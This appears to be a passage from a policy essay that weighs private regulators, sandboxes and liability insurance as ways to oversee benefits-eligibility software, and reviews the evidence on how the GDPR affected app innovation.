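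The obvious danger is that the vendor will hire whichever regulator is most lenient. Suppose a private regulator can earn an extra $200,000 a year by going easy on its clients, and would lose a licence worth $2 million if the state found out. Leniency stops paying only if

yearly chance of being caught > $200,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 10%.

A state that checked each regulator once in 20 years would catch at most 5 percent of them cheating in any year, so cheating would be worth the risk. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk and give two examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the aviation regulator had too little money to oversee the company properly.

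Public benefits add a conflict of interest. In Hadfield and Clark's examples, the government is separate from the firms it regulates. Here, the state would license the private regulators while one of its own agencies saved money from wrongful refusals. The power to revoke licences would therefore have to belong to someone outside the agency, such as an auditor who answers to the legislature. The requirement would have to cover the agency as well as the vendor, since officials may have chosen the thresholds or written the notices.

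There may also be too few vendors to keep several private regulators in business. Hadfield and Clark suggest enlarging small markets by letting a private regulator work in many places at once, with each government deciding whether to accept its methods and what results to demand. If ten states licensed the same regulators, a vendor might need only one set of tests, even if one state allowed 2 percent of claims to go wrong and another allowed 1 percent. States with small budgets could rely partly on the checks that richer ones had already made.

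### Private governance and sandboxes

Frazier prefers to let companies write their own rules. In The Regulatory Review, he argues that they can experiment with policies better than states can. Even a small startup may have more users than Wyoming has residents, and Google can change a policy without a long public consultation. He says states often fail to review old laws or repeal the ones that don't work.

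He admits that companies may keep their experiments secret, especially if they find a policy that would be good for the public but bad for business. His solution is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company can sell a new product under lighter rules while the government watches closely. The company faces reduced penalties for certain harms, and in return it shares more information and may have to give customers a quick way to report problems. The state can also run trials among the participants, such as tests of different privacy notices.

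For the benefits system, a sandbox might cover 5,000 claims for six months, with the vendor reporting every refusal. The state could send half of the refused claimants its usual letter and the other half a plainer one, to see which letter helped more people with good cases appeal. Michigan might have learned a great deal from such a trial before it sent out its MiDAS notices.

The lighter penalties are harder to justify in a sandbox for benefits, since claimants do not choose to join the trial. The state also cannot waive claimants' constitutional right to notice and a hearing in an agreement with a vendor. The sandbox would be fairer if the state paid every claim the software refused until a person reviewed the refusal. The speed Frazier admires in Google is less welcome in an agency, as ICE's change to its risk tool showed.

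### How insurance would put a price on errors

Insurance can act as a form of regulation, because an insurer that has to pay for a client's mistakes will want to know how often the client makes them and will charge careful clients less. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal to use private insurance instead of AI regulation in some contexts.

An insurer cares only about losses that somebody can make its client pay for. In the invented case, the incentive to improve the software depends heavily on who can recover their $2,500:

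| Who recovers damages | Expected payouts each year | Saving if the vendor halves its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wrongly refused | $20 million | $10 million |
| 2 percent of them | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Nobody | $0 | $0 |

In the top row, spending several million dollars on testing would be worthwhile. In the middle row, a $500,000 test would cost more than it saved in a year, even if it prevented 4,000 wrongful refusals. Benefits decisions are probably closer to the middle or bottom row, since few people appeal and fewer sue. Software errors also tend to come all at once, because one bad rule affects everyone it applies to. Insurers generally dislike such risks and might cap their payouts.

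Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price the risks of AI until the government has made clear who is liable for what. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes licensed "independent verification organisations". In this version of the regulatory market, private bodies compete to test AI systems against goals set by government. Insurers could charge verified developers less. A bill in Ohio would go further by having courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise.

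That presumption could make matters worse for someone refused a benefit. A claimant who sued the vendor would have to overcome it, probably by hiring an expert to find a fault the verifier missed. If lawsuits are rare, vendors also have little reason to seek the protection. Hadfield and Freedman's suggestion that governments buy only from verified vendors suits public benefits better, because it gives vendors a reason to improve their software whether or not anyone can sue.

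### If nobody can sue the state

American states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court unless they consent or Congress has validly removed their immunity. Some allow claims in their own courts, as Michigan did in the Bauserman case. A vendor does not automatically share a state's immunity, but a claimant may struggle to show that the vendor owed them a duty, or that the software, rather than an official's instructions, caused the loss.

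| | Licensed private regulator | Sandbox | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for errors? | The vendor may pay fines, but they need not go to claimants | Claimants, unless the state agrees to compensate them | The insurer, if its client is liable |
| Who can demand reasons? | The private regulator and the state | The state | The insurer, or a claimant who sues |
| Who can stop the system? | The private regulator, if the law lets it, or the state | The state, by ending the trial | Nobody directly, though an insurer can refuse cover |
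| What changes if the state is immune? | Little, since the regulator's power does not depend on lawsuits | Little, though claimants have one less way to recover | The state has little to insure, so premiums say little about its errors |

None of the three gives a claimant a right to reasons, which still has to come from due process or a statute. Courts can usually order state officials to stop violating federal law even when the state is immune from damages. Such an order may matter more than any of these arrangements to someone whose payments have just ended.

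A legislature could restore some of the pressure by making the vendor pay a fixed sum for each wrongful refusal. At $500 each, the 8,000 mistakes would cost $4 million a year, and an insurer would have a reason to inspect the software. But the vendor would probably raise its price to cover the risk. The vendor would also pay only for mistakes that somebody found, so the state would have to check refusals that nobody had appealed.

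### What the GDPR did to apps

Opponents of regulation also say that it prevents too much innovation. Much of their evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), one of the studies Dickinson cites, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019.

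The number of apps they observed rose to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by about 32 percent in a year. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

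A fall in new apps may not matter if the missing ones would have been useless. Suppose 1,000 apps normally appear and 10 become hits. A new cost that stops 470 of the apps will stop only failures if developers can predict which apps will succeed, but it will also stop about 5 hits if nobody can. The data look more like the second case. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the research organisation that circulated the paper, reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent.

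Janßen and colleagues then built a model of how developers decide whether to launch an app and how users choose among apps. In this model, the GDPR reduces consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 percent in the long run. The model leaves out any benefit from better privacy that users do not notice. Apps became less intrusive after the law, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

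The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of unregulated apps, because the GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review by Martin and von Grafenstein, cites research that offers other explanations. Google had changed how it reviewed apps and removed low-quality ones, Apple's store saw no similar wave of departures, and Europe supplied less than 18 percent of the Play Store's app revenue.

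These objections weaken the finding about departures more than the finding about new apps. A clear-out by Google could easily explain why old apps vanished from its store, but Janßen and colleagues found that new apps became about half as common on Apple's store too. Something else that affected both stores, such as a maturing market, could still explain that decline, especially since it began before the law took effect. The GDPR probably discouraged some apps, but 47 percent is better read as an upper estimate of its effect than as a measurement.

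### Better comparisons and smaller effects

Many other GDPR studies compare the change in Europe with the change in the United States over the same period. If European companies' use of cloud computing rose from 100 to 150 while American companies' use rose from 100 to 200, the estimated effect would be

(150 − 100) − (200 − 100) = −50,

even though European use had grown by half. The method works if the two would have grown equally without the law.

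One such study found that by 2020 European companies were storing 26 percent less data than American ones, relative to earlier trends. Martin and von Grafenstein reject it as evidence about the GDPR because the largest drop was in manufacturing, which probably uses less personal data than software or services, and because American investment in AI had grown rapidly in the same years. The newsletter Silicon Continent repeats the storage figure as a harm caused by the law and adds that venture capital deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent compared with the United States.

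Some of the more careful studies found modest effects. German survey data up to 2020 showed no fall in total innovation, but companies shifted towards improving existing products. Sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9 percent, while sales from smaller improvements rose by 1.8 percent. Several studies found that website visits and online revenue fell by roughly 5 to 15 percent.

The largest numbers come from surveys by Bitkom, a trade association for digital companies. In every year since 2020, at least 56 percent of the German companies that responded have said the GDPR made them abandon innovation projects or not attempt them. Bitkom's members have an interest in lighter rules, and companies may blame a law for projects that would have failed anyway. But in a 2019 survey by the research institute ZEW, 35 percent of respondents said the law had made innovation harder and fewer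 than 5 percent said it had helped.

Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find small effects but concluded that the GDPR has, on balance, done significant harm to innovation in Europe. They criticise many of the individual studies, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Dickinson cites this research as a warning against new technology laws, but also says that nobody knows whether the gains from privacy laws outweigh the losses.

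### Bradford's "false choice"

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, denies that countries must choose between strict technology laws and a successful technology industry. The gap between the two sides of the Atlantic is huge. European companies made up less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies 73 percent. But Bradford attributes the gap mainly to four other differences:

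- Europe's digital market is still divided along national lines, which makes it harder for a company to grow.
- European startups have less access to investment.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage people from taking risks.
- The EU does less than the United States to attract talented people from abroad.

This is a good reply to the claim that regulation explains why Europe has no Google, because Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all dominant long before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. It is a weaker reply to the studies of what changed after that date, because Europe's bankruptcy laws did not become harsher at the same time. A law can reduce innovation somewhat without being the main reason one continent has fallen behind another.

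The point about divided markets also applies to American states that want a common test for benefits software. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* notes that EU countries often apply even shared rules differently, which makes it more expensive to operate across borders. So the states would have to agree on how to run the test as well as what it measures.

*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) takes a position between Bradford and the critics. It was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from several of its members, including Amazon, Microsoft, Booking.com and some public regulators. Meyers and de Streel find that rules work best when they set ambitious goals and let companies decide how to meet them. Weak rules may add paperwork without changing behaviour, and very strict ones can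 drive companies out. Much of the evidence comes from environmental law, where there is reasonable support for the idea that strict rules steer companies towards new technologies, but economists still disagree about whether such rules make companies more productive overall.

### What complying with AI laws costs

The cost of AI laws themselves is harder to estimate. Meyers and de Streel mention the common complaint that the EU's AI Act burdens European developers disproportionately, but they do not estimate the cost. Frazier wrote in 2025 that legal fees for even updating a privacy policy can use up about 10 percent of a startup's monthly budget, but that figure is little help in estimating the cost of testing a benefits system. The AI Act's main duties for public bodies start only in December 2027, so for now any estimate of their full cost is a forecast.

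When estimates do appear, it will matter who paid for them. Bradford cites a 2020 study by the consultancy Oxera, which warned that the EU's planned rules for the largest online platforms could reduce innovation. Amazon, one of the companies the rules targeted, commissioned the study. The app study's funding raises less concern because some of its researchers received funding from the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which had no such obvious stake in the result.

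### From apps to benefits

The strongest part of the app study does not carry over well to public decisions. Having many new apps is valuable because nobody knows which will succeed, and people can ignore the failures. A state usually chooses one eligibility system for everyone, and claimants cannot avoid it if it works badly.

Some of the costs do carry over. Testing is largely a fixed cost, so it burdens small vendors most. A $400,000 test would be 2 percent of a $20 million contract but 40 percent of a $1 million one. This is another reason for the agency to run the tests itself.

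The closest parallel to a benefits agency may be medical research, which also uses sensitive records about people who need help. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a major German university hospital where researchers wanted to share data but shared very little because complying with the rules was so complicated. One Scandinavian research group said it had spent more time on the GDPR than on its research. These are individual accounts, and a study of Finnish medical registries found that the GDPR had not reduced research there, although a later national law had. But the accounts suggest that badly designed rules could obstruct oversight, because an outside auditor checking whether an agency wrongly refuses disabled people needs access to thousands of sensitive files.

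The app study measured only the costs of regulation because it could not put a value on privacy. A wrongful refusal, however, has a known value, at least in money, so a state can measure whether a test is worth its cost.

### What to buy and what to legislate

Private organisations could do much of the work of oversight, such as designing tests, re-examining samples of refusals, looking for errors that affect some groups more than others, and monitoring a system after each update. They can pay engineers more than most states can and spread the cost of a new testing tool over many clients. Insurers could contribute records of past losses if the law made someone pay for those losses.

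This division of labour has precedents. American railways agreed among themselves on standard time zones and track gauges. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit organisation, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. Hadfield and Freedman observe that private bodies have been good at technical coordination but have needed the backing of public authority to do more.

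For benefits decisions, the law would have to set how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, since vendors and claimants will disagree. It would also have to give auditors access to the files, require the agency to publish the auditors' findings, and specify who can switch the system off. Claimants would still need a legal right to reasons, to a hearing and to the money they should have received.

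Taxpayers would still pay for oversight if private companies ran the tests, because a vendor that has to hire a private regulator will add the fee to its price. Hadfield and Clark also accept that the government would still need its own technical experts to judge whether the private regulators are any good.
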